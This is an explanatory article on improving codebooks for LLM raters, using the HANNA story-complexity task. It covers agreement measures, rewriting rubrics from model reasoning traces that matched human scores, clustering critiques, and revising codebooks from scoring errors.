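# Refining annotation codebooks from model reasoning for prompted LLM raters

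## Codebooks, LLM raters and measures of agreement

Researchers who study large collections of text, and companies that test what their AI systems write, often need to score qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the helpfulness of an answer or the complexity of a story. They use raters, who read each text and assign a score. To make different raters score alike, they give them a codebook, which consists of task instructions and a rubric. The task instructions cover what to read, what to look for and weigh, and in what order. The rubric defines what earns each score.

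Since about 2023, many of these raters have been large language models. An LLM rater, which many papers call an LLM judge, receives the codebook and a text in its prompt and returns a score or label. Human raters can ask a colleague what a vague phrase means, but a model usually has only the codebook's wording. Codebook refinement means rewriting that wording so that raters score more reliably.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of rubrics in AI to educational measurement. It distinguishes between holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

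### A codebook for story complexity

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 short stories written in response to 96 one-sentence prompts. People wrote 96 of the stories, and ten story-generating systems wrote the rest. Three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk scored each story from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity.

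*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) later used the complexity scores to test LLM raters, and it includes a codebook for the task. The task instructions mostly cover procedure and include nothing on how to look for complexity. The rater should read the prompt, a human-written story on the same prompt, and the story to be scored. If the story breaks off mid-sentence, the rater should treat it as if it ended just before the break. The rater should not lower a story's complexity score for straying from its prompt. The table shows the rubric's five levels beside those in the HANNA paper's appendix.

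| Score | Codebook printed by Zhang and colleagues | Scale shown to the HANNA workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very simple, no elaborate elements | Extremely simple setting, only one or two characters or concepts |
| 2 | "Somewhat simple", few elaborate elements | One or two characters, a simple plot, perhaps a sign of time or place |
| 3 | "Some complexity", but certain areas lack depth | At least one feature from a list |
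| 4 | "Mostly complex", minor areas lack depth | At least two features from the list |
| 5 | "Highly complex and elaborate throughout" | At least three features from the list |

The list in the right-hand column has five entries: complex concepts, realistic characters, an intricate plot, an underlying history or circumstances, and precise descriptions.

In the middle column, the levels differ mainly in words of degree. Suppose a story has six characters, two timelines and a system of magic, none of them developed. A rater who counts elaborate elements might give it a 4, while one who looks for depth might give it a 2, even if both have read the rubric carefully. The distinction between 3 and 4 is no clearer, since it depends on whether the areas that lack depth are "certain" or "minor".

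Zhang and colleagues found this disagreement between two models rating a disjointed story about a daily routine, snow and a mysterious gift. The story had a human score of 2. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet gave it a 1, reasoning that disconnected fragments have no complexity. DeepSeek V3.1 gave it a 3, reasoning that the surreal, disjointed touches added complexity.

As the two columns show, the workers used a scale that counts features, while the codebook that Zhang and colleagues print as the original has a vaguer scale. The human and model scores are therefore based on different rubrics. This affects later work built on the example, because when a rewritten codebook outperforms the original, some of the gain may come from concreteness that the human raters' scale already had.

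The workers also disagreed when counting features, since whether a plot is intricate or a character realistic is a matter of judgement. One human-written story, about an exterminator who must fight every creature he killed, received complexity scores of 1, 3 and 4 from its three raters. Across the dataset, Chhun and colleagues put the reliability of the three workers' average complexity score at 0.56, where 1 would be perfect. This was the highest of the six criteria; surprise was the lowest, at 0.28. The Spearman–Brown formula, which converts the reliability of an average into that of a single rater, gives about 0.30 for one worker's complexity score.

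### How people repair a codebook

Teams that code interviews and documents have faced this problem for decades, and they address it with pilot coding, in which two or more people separately apply a draft codebook to the same sample. The coders measure their agreement, review the cases where they differ, rewrite the definitions that caused the disagreements and code again. The textbook chapter *Achieving Reliability* gives an example in which two coders each made 16 choices among the categories business, user, system and team. They agreed on 14. In the other two cases, one coder chose "system" and the other "team", so they know which two definitions to revise.

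*It's not about the capture, it's about what we can learn*, a study of experts' views on wearable sensors for measuring how people walk, illustrates the work involved in developing a codebook. One researcher read every text twice and drafted the codebook. A second tried the draft on a single text, and the two refined it. A third researcher then joined them. All three coded another text by hand using the second draft, then met online to settle the final version.

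Zhang and colleagues modelled their automatic procedure on this practice, for which they cite O'Connor and Joffe's 2020 guidelines on reliability between coders. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, finds that those guidelines give no advice on how to work through a disagreement or document the outcome. He wants teams to agree on a procedure beforehand and log every change to the codebook. He worries that discussion can end with one coder giving in to a colleague who is more senior or feels more strongly. The agreement figure then rises, but the codebook may be as unclear as before.

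Halpin also distinguishes reliability within the team that wrote a codebook from reliability among outsiders who have only the document. A codebook can work for the team, whose members remember what they meant, and still fail for outsiders. An LLM rater is always an outsider. The threshold for sufficient agreement is a matter of convention. Some of the guidelines Halpin reviews require 0.8 or 0.9, while a widely used older scale labels anything above 0.6 "substantial".

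Raters on crowdsourcing platforms seldom meet, so researchers built discussion into the software. Zhang and colleagues count Revolt (2017) and WingIt (2018) among these systems. Crowd workers in such workflows typically flag ambiguities in the instructions, which an expert or another round of discussion then resolves.

Some disagreements between raters will remain however the codebook is rewritten. *Achieving Reliability* contrasts transparent phenomena, such as whether a speaker mentions an author by name, with opaque ones, such as whether a speaker is deliberately lying, which perhaps only the speaker can judge. Most of what people code lies between the two. A story's complexity is probably closer to the transparent end than its power to engage a reader, so a codebook can improve agreement on complexity more than on engagement.

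### Anchored scales

Vague rating levels were a problem in staff appraisal long before anyone rated machine-written stories. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall proposed a remedy, developed for rating nurses. Head nurses named the qualities that mattered in the job and wrote examples of behaviour that would show a high, acceptable or low degree of each. A second group then received the examples without their headings and assigned each one to a quality. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, and they dropped the examples that the second group did not assign to their original quality. Judges placed the remaining examples on a numerical scale, and an example became an anchor only if the judges largely agreed on its position.

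The result is a behaviourally anchored rating scale. The anchored rubrics used in text evaluation derive from it, and they define levels by concrete, observable features and not only by words such as "somewhat". *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for LLM raters, encourages clear behavioural anchors for every scale with ordered levels. The HANNA workers' complexity scale is only partly anchored, because it names features that a rater can look for but gives no example of a "precise description" or an "intricate plot". Two raters are likely to disagree about what counts as either.

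### Steering a model through its prompt

A team that has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can train it further on scored examples. Companies with proprietary models generally don't release the weights. Their customers send text through an interface and get text back, so they have to put any information about the task in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues compare prompting an LLM rater to training a new human annotator, to whom an expert can give a codebook, scored examples, and an explanation of each score. The codebook and examples fit easily into a prompt. Examples alone may bring only a modest gain. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini 3 Flash grade university chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, adding five scored examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions. The examples corrected 54 errors but introduced 32 new ones.

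Explanations are harder to find, because most datasets contain only labels. Writing out a chain of reasoning takes an annotator far longer than picking a number, most annotation tools have no field for it, and it is difficult to pay people in a way that encourages careful explanations. For HANNA, workers were paid 28 cents to read the material and give six scores, a task expected to take 90 to 120 seconds. Asking for a written reason for each score would have multiplied the cost. Some datasets do include reasoning. The survey *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) lists several in its table of datasets for story evaluation, including a set of 12,669 human-written stories scored from 1 to 5, but marks HANNA as having none.

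Better wording helps only if the model acts on it, and an early experiment on HANNA gives some reason to doubt that models do. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had several models score all 1,056 stories on the six criteria with four different prompts. One prompt asked for a score and an explanation. Another added the detailed guidelines from the original annotation, including the feature-counting scale for complexity. The guidelines did not improve the correlation with human scores, so concrete levels don't guarantee better ratings. One possible explanation in the paper is that the models responded to vocabulary, syntax and grammar whichever criterion the prompt named, in which case no rubric would have made much difference. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which were small or old even then, so it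 is weak evidence of what current models do with a detailed rubric.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers compare scores before and after a codebook is changed to find out whether the new version is better. They use several measures, and the same rater can look much better on one than on another.

Kendall's tau measures only how well two raters agree on the order of items. For n items, tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), where C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite order. It runs from −1, a complete reversal, to 1. Five-point scales produce many ties, and a common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for them.

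ICC3 is an intraclass correlation for a fixed set of raters. It is calculated from a table with one row per item and one column per rater. An analysis of variance splits the variation into differences between items, constant differences between raters, and a remainder. If M is the mean square for items, R the mean square for the remainder and k the number of raters, then ICC3 = (M − R) / (M + (k − 1)R). The formula leaves out constant differences between raters, so a rater who always scores one point higher than the others does not lower ICC3. The HANNA paper used ICC2k, which is lowered by such differences and measures the reliability of the average score from several raters. Its value of 0.56 for complexity is therefore not comparable with an ICC3 value.

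Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the model's scores and the human scores. It is 0 for a perfect match, and it is the only measure here for which lower is better.

Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. If p is the share of items on which the raters agree and e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each rater uses each score, then kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e). For the 16 decisions in *Achieving Reliability*, raw agreement of 0.88 gives a kappa of 0.83. The correction can be large when one label dominates. Suppose two raters check 100 summaries for errors, and each flags five, but never the same one. They agree on 90 summaries, yet kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, because raters who each flagged five at random would agree on 90.5 on average.

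On an ordered scale, plain kappa penalises a 4 in place of a 5 as heavily as a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) instead penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed mean squared gap between the two raters' scores to the mean squared gap expected if their scores were paired at random. Rao and Callison-Burch use QWK for ordered scales and plain kappa for yes-or-no criteria and unordered categories.

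The measures can differ widely on the same scores. For example, four stories have human scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. All six pairs of stories are in the right order, so tau is 1. Every model score is exactly one point too high, so the MSE is 1, and ICC3 is also 1 because it ignores a constant difference between raters. No scores match exactly, and chance would produce 3 matches in 16, so kappa is (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or −0.23. Random pairing would give a mean squared gap of 3.5, so QWK is 1 − 1/3.5, about 0.71.

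| Measure | Model scores 2, 3, 4, 5 | Model scores 2, 1, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.33 |
| ICC3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| MSE | 1 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| QWK | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Both models are off by one point on every story, so they have the same MSE. But the first model puts the stories in the right order and scores each one a point too high, so subtracting one point from each of its scores makes them match the human scores exactly. The second model reverses the order of two pairs of stories, which can't be fixed by shifting all its scores by the same amount.

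Real LLM raters can resemble the first model. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 synthetic chatbot conversations and compared its overall scores, on a range from 0 to 1, with reference labels. Spearman's correlation, another measure of rank order, was 0.810, but the model's scores were 0.170 too high on average. On the four criteria with ordered levels, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. This rater would look better in a study that reported only rank correlation than in one that reported only exact matches. Zhang and colleagues use tau as their main measure and also report ICC3 and MSE. Of the three, only MSE reflects whether a rater's scores are consistently too high.

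Researchers disagree about what to do when a model's scores keep differing from human scores. Zhang and colleagues collect the step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before reaching the same score as the human raters, and they build the new codebook from it. Others revise the codebook's wording wherever the model's score differed from the human one. A third group would let experts decide which rules the codebook should contain, since a rule that raises agreement on one sample may still be a bad rule. A fourth would keep the codebook fixed and calibrate the scores by fitting a mapping from the model's raw scores to the human scale on a labelled sample.

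## Building a codebook from reasoning that reached the human rating

HANNA contains 19,008 human scores but no reasons for them, so Zhang and colleagues have a model supply the reasons. The model scores each story many times, and they keep its reasoning from a run that reached the human score. They then use that reasoning to rewrite the codebook. They released the method in October 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

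### The case for using successful reasoning

A codebook has to lead raters to the right score, and a matched trace records which features of the text a model considered, and in what order, before it reached the score that people gave. The people may have had other reasons, and Zhang and colleagues say only that a match makes similar reasoning more likely. But the codebook's next user will also be a model, and a model can carry out steps taken from a model's own successful reasoning. An expert's rule might be better but too subtle for an LLM rater to apply.

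Filtering by the human score also ties the rewriting, loosely, to the raters' idea of what they are scoring. Without that filter, a model asked to improve a rubric for complexity will write something plausible, but its idea of complexity may have little to do with the raters' idea. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier automatic methods relied on what a language model could find in the data or write unaided, without feedback from human annotation.

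A single trace is a poor guide, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from Rao and Callison-Burch's similarly named framework, gives an example from a geometry problem. The problem asks how many rhombuses with sides of 0.4 units make up a telescopic door that extends to a width of 8 units. Two solutions pass a check of the final answer, which is 20. One divides 8 by 0.4 to get 20. The other also gets 20, but then halves it to 10, adds one to make 11, and finally declares that the number should be 20 after all.

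To separate sound steps from lucky ones, Jia and colleagues sample several solutions to the same problem, discard the wrong ones and have a language model list the steps that the correct ones share. They argue that a step found in many correct solutions is probably essential, while one found in only a few is probably spurious or unnecessary. This produced checklists for 26,144 of 38,870 training problems, averaging about 3.5 steps each. They then trained a model both to follow the checklists and to answer correctly, and it reached state-of-the-art results on six benchmarks. This is good evidence that shared steps are worth extracting when a problem has one correct answer. It is less certain that the same holds for rating a story's complexity, since two readers can give a 3 for different but equally sensible reasons.

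The method also works on datasets that contain only labels, so nobody has to pay raters for explanations. It produces a codebook that a researcher can read, correct and give to any model, including one whose weights are not public. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewritten codebook might help human raters too, though they did not test this.

### Collecting matched traces

The procedure needs one human score per text. Where a dataset gives several raters' scores, Zhang and colleagues drop any text whose scores have a standard deviation above 1.0 and use the median score for each remaining text. The HANNA story about the exterminator has complexity scores of 1, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 or 1.5, depending on the formula, so they drop it. A story with scores of 2, 3 and 3 stays in and gets a 3. With three raters, the median is always a score that one of them gave,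 so a model can match it exactly, which it could not do with the mean of 2.67.

This filter removes a large part of some datasets. It keeps 88% of the ratings in a collection of news summaries, 54% in HANNA and 35% in a set of translations from Chinese to English. Zhang and colleagues also keep all the essays and chatbot answers they use, because these have a single combined score. Dropping contentious texts makes sense, because the median of 1, 3 and 4 is a poor guide to how complex a story is. But the new codebook is then based only on texts that people scored alike, so it may offer little help with the borderline cases where raters need it most.

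In the paper's notation, the human data are a set of pairs, D_human = {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, where xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its human score and i runs from 1 to N. The generator model receives the original codebook C and the text xᵢ, and it writes k traces independently. The j-th trace is t′ᵢⱼ, and it ends in the score y′ᵢⱼ. The matched traces for text i are

T′ᵢ = {t′ᵢⱼ, j ∈ {1, …, k} | y′ᵢⱼ = yᵢ}.

Zhang and colleagues keep only the first trace in this set, t′ᵢ. This gives a dataset with reasoning, D_reason = {(xᵢ, t′ᵢ, yᵢ)}.

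They set k to 16 and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.0 so that the 16 runs differ. They use two generator models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, because both show their complete reasoning. Each model produces its own set of traces, which leads to a separate codebook.

Rejection sampling means generating many candidates and discarding those that fail a test. Researchers had already used it to train models on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) applied it to LLM raters that choose the better of two responses. The procedure samples several judgements, removes those whose verdict disagrees with the known label and picks one of the rest at random. If none remain, it drops the example. The selected judgements become training data for the next version of the rater. Zhang and colleagues also train models on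 their matched traces, but their new idea is to turn the traces into a codebook. They keep the first match instead of a random one, which makes no statistical difference because the runs are independent.

Sixteen runs are usually enough to find a match. If each run has probability p of ending on the human score, the probability of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is 97% for p = 0.2, 56% for p = 0.05, and 15% for p = 0.01. So a text drops out only if the model seldom or never agrees with people about it. A model that picked one of five scores at random would have p = 0.2 and would match on almost every text, so a match by itself is weak evidence of shared reasoning. The selection also weights every text equally, so a trace from a story that the model nearly always scores differently from people counts as much as one from a story where they always agree.

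Zhang and colleagues print one matched trace in full, in which the model rates a story for engagement. In the story, a tired game-player goes home to feed his family and then finds himself in a game with a genie over the ocean. The model first summarises the plot. It then notes that the mixture of mundane and surreal events might intrigue some readers and lose others, that the changes of scene are jarring, and that the imagery is vivid but hard to follow. It gives the story a 2. The trace therefore contains a procedure (read, summarise, weigh) that can inform new task instructions, along with evaluative remarks that can inform a new rubric.

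Many commercial models show users only a brief summary of their reasoning. For these models, Zhang and colleagues tried supplying the text with its human score and asking the model to explain how someone could arrive at that score. They then delete every mention of the score and have another model check whether the remaining reasoning still leads to it. This takes more model calls, and for story engagement the resulting codebook helped less than one built from ordinary reasoning traces.

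### From shared steps to task instructions

To produce the new task instructions, Zhang and colleagues sample 10 matched traces at each rating level, or 50 on a five-point scale. Sampling equally from every level prevents the most common score from dominating. They give a language model these traces and the original codebook, and prompt it to extract "a concrete and concise step-by-step instruction" that an annotator could follow without training. The model may change only the instructions, not the rubric.

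The paper describes this stage as summarising the reasoning patterns that the traces have in common, but the prompt does not ask for common patterns, so the model could take a step that occurs in only one trace out of 50. Work on AI agents suggests that the wording of such a prompt matters. *RISED* (2026) extracts criteria for good behaviour from records of agents' attempts at tasks. Extracting them directly from successful attempts was difficult at first, but a more structured prompt made it easier. This prompt tells the model to start from the action that achieved the goal, work backwards to the steps that action required, remove irrelevant actions, describe the remaining sequence in general terms, and then write one to three criteria. For failed attempts, the prompt tells the model to count each kind of error and report the two to four most frequent. A similar instruction to count would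 fit easily into the prompt for task instructions.

Jia and colleagues compare several solutions to one problem, so a step the solutions share is probably necessary for that problem. Zhang and colleagues instead pool one trace from each of many stories, so a step that recurs across the traces likely suits any story, such as identifying the characters. Such a step may be just as common in the traces that reached the wrong score.

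Comparing the matched traces with the rejected ones could settle this, but the method doesn't use the rejected traces. If 90% of both groups begin by identifying the characters, that step does not explain the matches. A step found in 60% of matched traces and 20% of rejected ones would be a better candidate. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for problems with known answers. GPT-5 writes several solutions to each problem, the procedure sorts them into correct and flawed ones, and the model compares the two groups to write a checklist. The resulting collection covers 16,000 problems. For a codebook, the comparison would need no further sampling, because the generator has already written the rejected traces.

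Generic steps can be useful even if they are no more common in matched traces than in rejected ones. Two raters using the same rubric may reach different scores if one begins with a story's overall structure and the other with its odd details. Telling both to list the story's elements first gives them the same material to judge.

### From critiques to level descriptions

The rubric needs more traces. Zhang and colleagues sample 50 at each score level and keep one trace per text, so a five-point scale requires at least 250 labelled texts and 4,000 runs of the generator model. A researcher with a small dataset may not have 50 texts at a level that people seldom use.

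A second prompt has the model extract every critique in each trace that helps to evaluate the quality in question. The output must contain only these critiques, written as sentences on separate lines. From the trace about the genie, the model might extract the remarks that the scene changes are jarring and that the story is hard to follow, and leave out the plot summary.

Some critiques are not typical of their rating level. For example, a good story can have an abrupt ending, and the trace that gives it a 4 will probably mention this. To find the typical critiques, Zhang and colleagues use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A clustering algorithm then groups the vectors, and the method keeps the critiques whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity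 to their group's centroid, the average of its vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a cluster contains three critiques with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is about (0.8, 0.467), which has length 0.926.

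| Critique vector | Dot product with centroid | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.86 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.920 | 0.99 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.853 | 0.92 |

All three vectors have a length of 1, so dividing each dot product by 0.926 gives the cosine. The second critique is the closest to the centroid, and the method keeps it.

Choosing the central critique guards against remarks that apply to only one text. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) describes this risk in a related method, which infers general principles from people's preferences and picks one at random from each cluster. In test runs, many principles were closely tailored to the example they came from, and any of these could be picked to represent a whole cluster.

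Zhang and colleagues do not state which clustering algorithm they used, how many clusters they formed or how many critiques they kept from each. Anyone reproducing this stage has to find these details in the accompanying code or choose them. The number of clusters can affect the rubric. With five clusters, remarks about thin characters and thin plots may share a cluster, and only one of them may reach the rubric. With 50, a complaint that occurs in two traces may get its own cluster.

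*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about how it uses clustering to sort the strategies that models use when they reason. Lee, Kim and colleagues extracted 4,057 contrasting pairs of strategies, such as top-down and bottom-up, and embedded them. They then reduced the pairs to six dimensions with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Each group's representative is its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. In the example above, this would also be the second critique, whose cosines with the other two add up to 1.76, compared with 1.40 for the first and 1.56 for the third. Human judges found 92% to 97% of the results reasonable at the various stages, against 51% for a set of predefined categories. Clustering can therefore produce categories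 that people find sensible, but those categories may not help a rater distinguish a 2 from a 3.

Clustering also requires choosing how many members should represent each cluster. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which infers principles from people's preferences and values, has a model summarise the five principles closest to each cluster's mean. When the model summarised all the principles in a large cluster, it sometimes produced an overly long principle that just listed the details of the individual ones.

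In the last step, a model receives a third prompt containing the original codebook and the selected critiques, each with its rating level. The model must summarise the critiques into a single rubric based on the pattern across levels, changing only the criteria. The prompt has no separate field for the size of each cluster. Unless the critiques include that information, nothing in the prompt distinguishes a critique that represents 60 others from one that represents three.

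Zhang and colleagues varied the number of traces for one task, rating how engaging short stories are. The table shows Kendall's tau and the mean squared error between the models' and human scores.

| Traces for instructions / rubric | Kendall's tau | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| None (original codebook) | 0.303 | 2.044 |
| 5 / 20 | 0.370 | 1.622 |
| 10 / 50 (their usual setting) | 0.380 | 1.525 |
| 20 / 60 | 0.396 | 1.737 |
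| 30 / 70 | 0.363 | 1.857 |

Even the smallest setting improved on the original codebook, so a researcher with few labelled texts might still benefit. The MSE gets worse above 10 and 50. This could be chance, since the test covers a single criterion, or a summary of more traces may become more generic.

### Typical critiques and distinguishing critiques

The clustering finds critiques that are typical of a level, but a rubric needs critiques that distinguish one level from the next. Suppose the remark that a story's characters are underdeveloped appears in 40% of the traces at level 2 and 40% of those at level 3. The remark is typical of both levels, so it doesn't help a rater choose between them. Now suppose the remark that the scenes are unconnected appears in 30% of traces at level 2 and 5% at level 3. If the two levels are equally frequent, a story that attracts this second remark is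 six times as likely to be a 2 as a 3. A method that looks for typical critiques may still prefer the first remark because it is more common.

The final prompt offers some protection. The model that writes the rubric receives critiques from every level and has to look for a pattern across them, so it may leave out a complaint that appears at two levels. But it receives only the critiques kept after clustering, so it can't recover any rarer, more informative remark that was dropped.

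Methods that infer principles from human preferences have a more direct remedy, which is to test the principles against those preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with people's choices between pairs of AI responses and looks for a short list of principles that would explain them. A language model proposes candidates, and the method clusters them and picks one from each cluster. It then tests whether each principle helps a model reconstruct the original choices, and ranks the principles by the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones.

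The same test would work on critiques. It would use 100 stories scored 2 and 100 scored 3, and predict a 2 whenever a critique applies.

| Critique | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions | Difference | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdeveloped characters | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unconnected scenes | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0.86 |

The right-hand column is close to the measure in *Beyond Preferences*, which divides a principle's correct predictions by the number of cases where the principle is relevant plus a smoothing factor. The smoothing factor keeps a principle from ranking first just because it was right in the only case where it applied. With a factor of 1, that principle would score 0.5 instead of 1.

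Another remedy is to ask for distinguishing criteria from the start. *SibylSense* (2026) includes a baseline prompt that shows a model pairs of good and bad responses and asks for criteria that separate most of the good ones from most of the bad ones, avoiding criteria that both satisfy. A prompt for a rubric could do this for neighbouring levels by showing critiques of stories that scored 2 beside critiques of stories that scored 3. Neither remedy requires new human scores. Zhang and colleagues already have 50 traces per level, enough to count roughly how often each critique occurs.

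### The complexity codebook before and after

The original codebook's instructions for rating story complexity covered procedure but not how to look for complexity. Under the rewritten instructions, which are based on traces from DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, the rater should look for elements such as characters, events, plot, themes and setting. The rater should then consider whether these are developed, connected and coherent, and whether the story has a structured progression. The new rubric keeps the five levels and adds detail to each.

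| Score | Refined rubric | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very simple and without depth, with no intricate or developed elements | Depth and development |
| 2 | Somewhat simple, with few elements, which are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected | What is wrong with the elements |
| 3 | Some complexity and multiple elements, but without enough depth, development or coherence | The number of elements and how they fit together |
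| 4 | Mostly complex, with several developed elements and minor areas to expand or refine | Elements that are developed |
| 5 | Highly elaborate, with multiple layers that form a cohesive whole | Examples, including detailed world-building and depth of character |

The rubric keeps all its words of degree, including "very", "somewhat", "mostly" and "highly". But they now come with features a rater can look for, so the rubric is closer to an anchored one. It is still vaguer than the feature-counting scale the HANNA workers used.

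The level descriptions overlap. A lack of depth appears in both 1 and 3, and a lack of development in both 2 and 3. The main difference between 2 and 3 is whether the story has "few" elements or "multiple" ones. Two raters who agree that a story is underdeveloped could still disagree about whether three characters and a mystery count as "few".

Even so, the new codebook resolves some cases that the old one left open. The imaginary story with six characters, two timelines and a system of magic, none of them developed, could have received a 2 or a 4 under the original wording. It now gets a 3 because it has multiple elements but lacks development. Similarly, under the new instructions, a story that attempts a "multi-layered exploration of ideas" should count as more complex even if the attempt is not fully realised. Neither the original codebook nor the scale that the HANNA workers saw contains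 this rule about what complexity is. A language model wrote it based on other models' reasoning, so a researcher who adopts the codebook should decide whether to accept the rule.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the disjointed story about snow and a mysterious gift, to which Claude 4 Sonnet had given a 1 and DeepSeek V3.1 a 3. Under the new codebook, both gave it the human score of 2. Claude listed the narrator's routine, the home setting, the dialogue and the atmosphere, then called the development weak and the ideas fragmented, quoting the description of level 2 almost word for word. DeepSeek listed the narrator, a teacher, a child and the snowy setting, and described the story as linear but disjointed and somewhat simple, with disconnected elements.

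Zhang and colleagues attribute the original disagreement to two causes. Claude had started with an overall judgement about structure, while DeepSeek had started with the surreal details, and the new instructions gave them the same starting point. The old rubric was also too abstract to settle whether disjointed details add complexity, and the new one places fragmented elements at level 2. This explanation fits what the two models wrote, but it rests on one story that the paper chose as an illustration. Both models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, so either might have changed its score on a second run with the old codebook.

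The complete refined codebook in the paper's appendix mistakenly mixes two criteria, which would mislead a rater. Its first steps and its rating levels concern complexity, but several later instructions concern engagement. Under those instructions, the rater considers whether abrupt shifts make the story harder to engage with and whether vivid details make it more engaging. If a story is irrelevant to its prompt, the rater considers only how engaging it is. One line reads "Rate solely based on the Engagement criterion". A rater who followed the whole codebook would have to score engagement on a scale for complexity.

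The mistake may have arisen in the pipeline, for example if traces for the two criteria were mixed or if someone combined the instructions from one codebook with the rubric from another. Or Zhang and colleagues may have introduced it only when they assembled the appendix, in which case it did not affect their experiments. Either way, someone should read a generated codebook in full before using it. A quick search for the names of the other criteria would have found this error.

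### Mining traces for errors

Incorrect reasoning can also supply a rubric. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of errors from reasoning traces that led to wrong answers in mathematics, coding and chemical engineering. The taxonomy helps a model judge whether a new trace will end in a wrong answer. Raters in this work score reasoning, whereas an LLM rater of stories scores the stories themselves.

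The procedure first compresses each trace to the steps that influenced its answer, because models often explore ideas and then abandon them. A language model then compares the compressed trace with the correct solution and describes what went wrong. Each entry in the resulting taxonomy has an error description of under 25 words, a keyword and details of how to recognise the error. After the model groups related keywords, the taxonomies contain 234 to 296 entries. These are too many to apply at once, so the rater picks the keywords relevant to a trace and checks only the entries under them. If any entry applies, the rater marks the trace as wrong.

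With the taxonomy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 63% of incorrect coding traces, up from 12% without it. The share rose from 16% to 61% in mathematics and from 78% to 83% in chemical engineering. Balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect traces equal weight, rose by less, from 0.56 to 0.68 in coding and from 0.54 to 0.59 in mathematics, because the rater also rejected more correct traces.

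Zhang and colleagues have no compression step, so their extraction prompt can pick up a critique that the generator model produced and then rejected. Experiments with the error taxonomy suggest this could matter. When Weir and colleagues had the rater judge new traces without compressing them first, balanced accuracy in coding fell from 0.68 to 0.49, although some of the full traces were also too long for the model and had to be cut. In a later experiment with shorter traces, they also built the taxonomy without compression, but did not compare it with one built from compressed traces.

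They also tested the rater on the traces they had used to build the taxonomy of errors. It recognised only 44% of the incorrect traces in coding, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering. A model can describe an error when it has the correct solution, but later fail to recognise that error without the solution. The same could happen with critiques of stories, since a remark that fits a level in a trace may be hard to apply to a new text.

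The taxonomy was least useful on questions in philosophy and psychology, the tested subjects closest to the qualities that codebooks usually cover. Balanced accuracy was 0.567 with the taxonomy and 0.571 without it. Weir and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, which combined two fields with very different errors and offered no simple way to establish which traces were correct. Correctness is also hard to establish for a researcher who scores engagement or helpfulness, because human scores are the only standard available and don't show which step in a trace was wrong.

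## Revising the codebook from scoring errors

A second group of methods starts from cases where the model's score differed from the human score, whereas a codebook built from matched traces draws only on cases where the two agreed. The model scores a sample of texts, a program compares its scores with the human scores, and a language model reads the disagreements and rewrites the codebook to prevent them.

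### Why start from errors

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* that disagreements with human scores show where a rubric failed to guide the scorer, and so how to revise it. If people gave a response a 2 and the model gave it a 1, the model is applying too strict a standard for a 2, and its written rationale often includes the requirement it treated as unmet. A correct score doesn't show which sentence of the codebook needs to change, because the model may have followed good guidance or ignored a misleading instruction.

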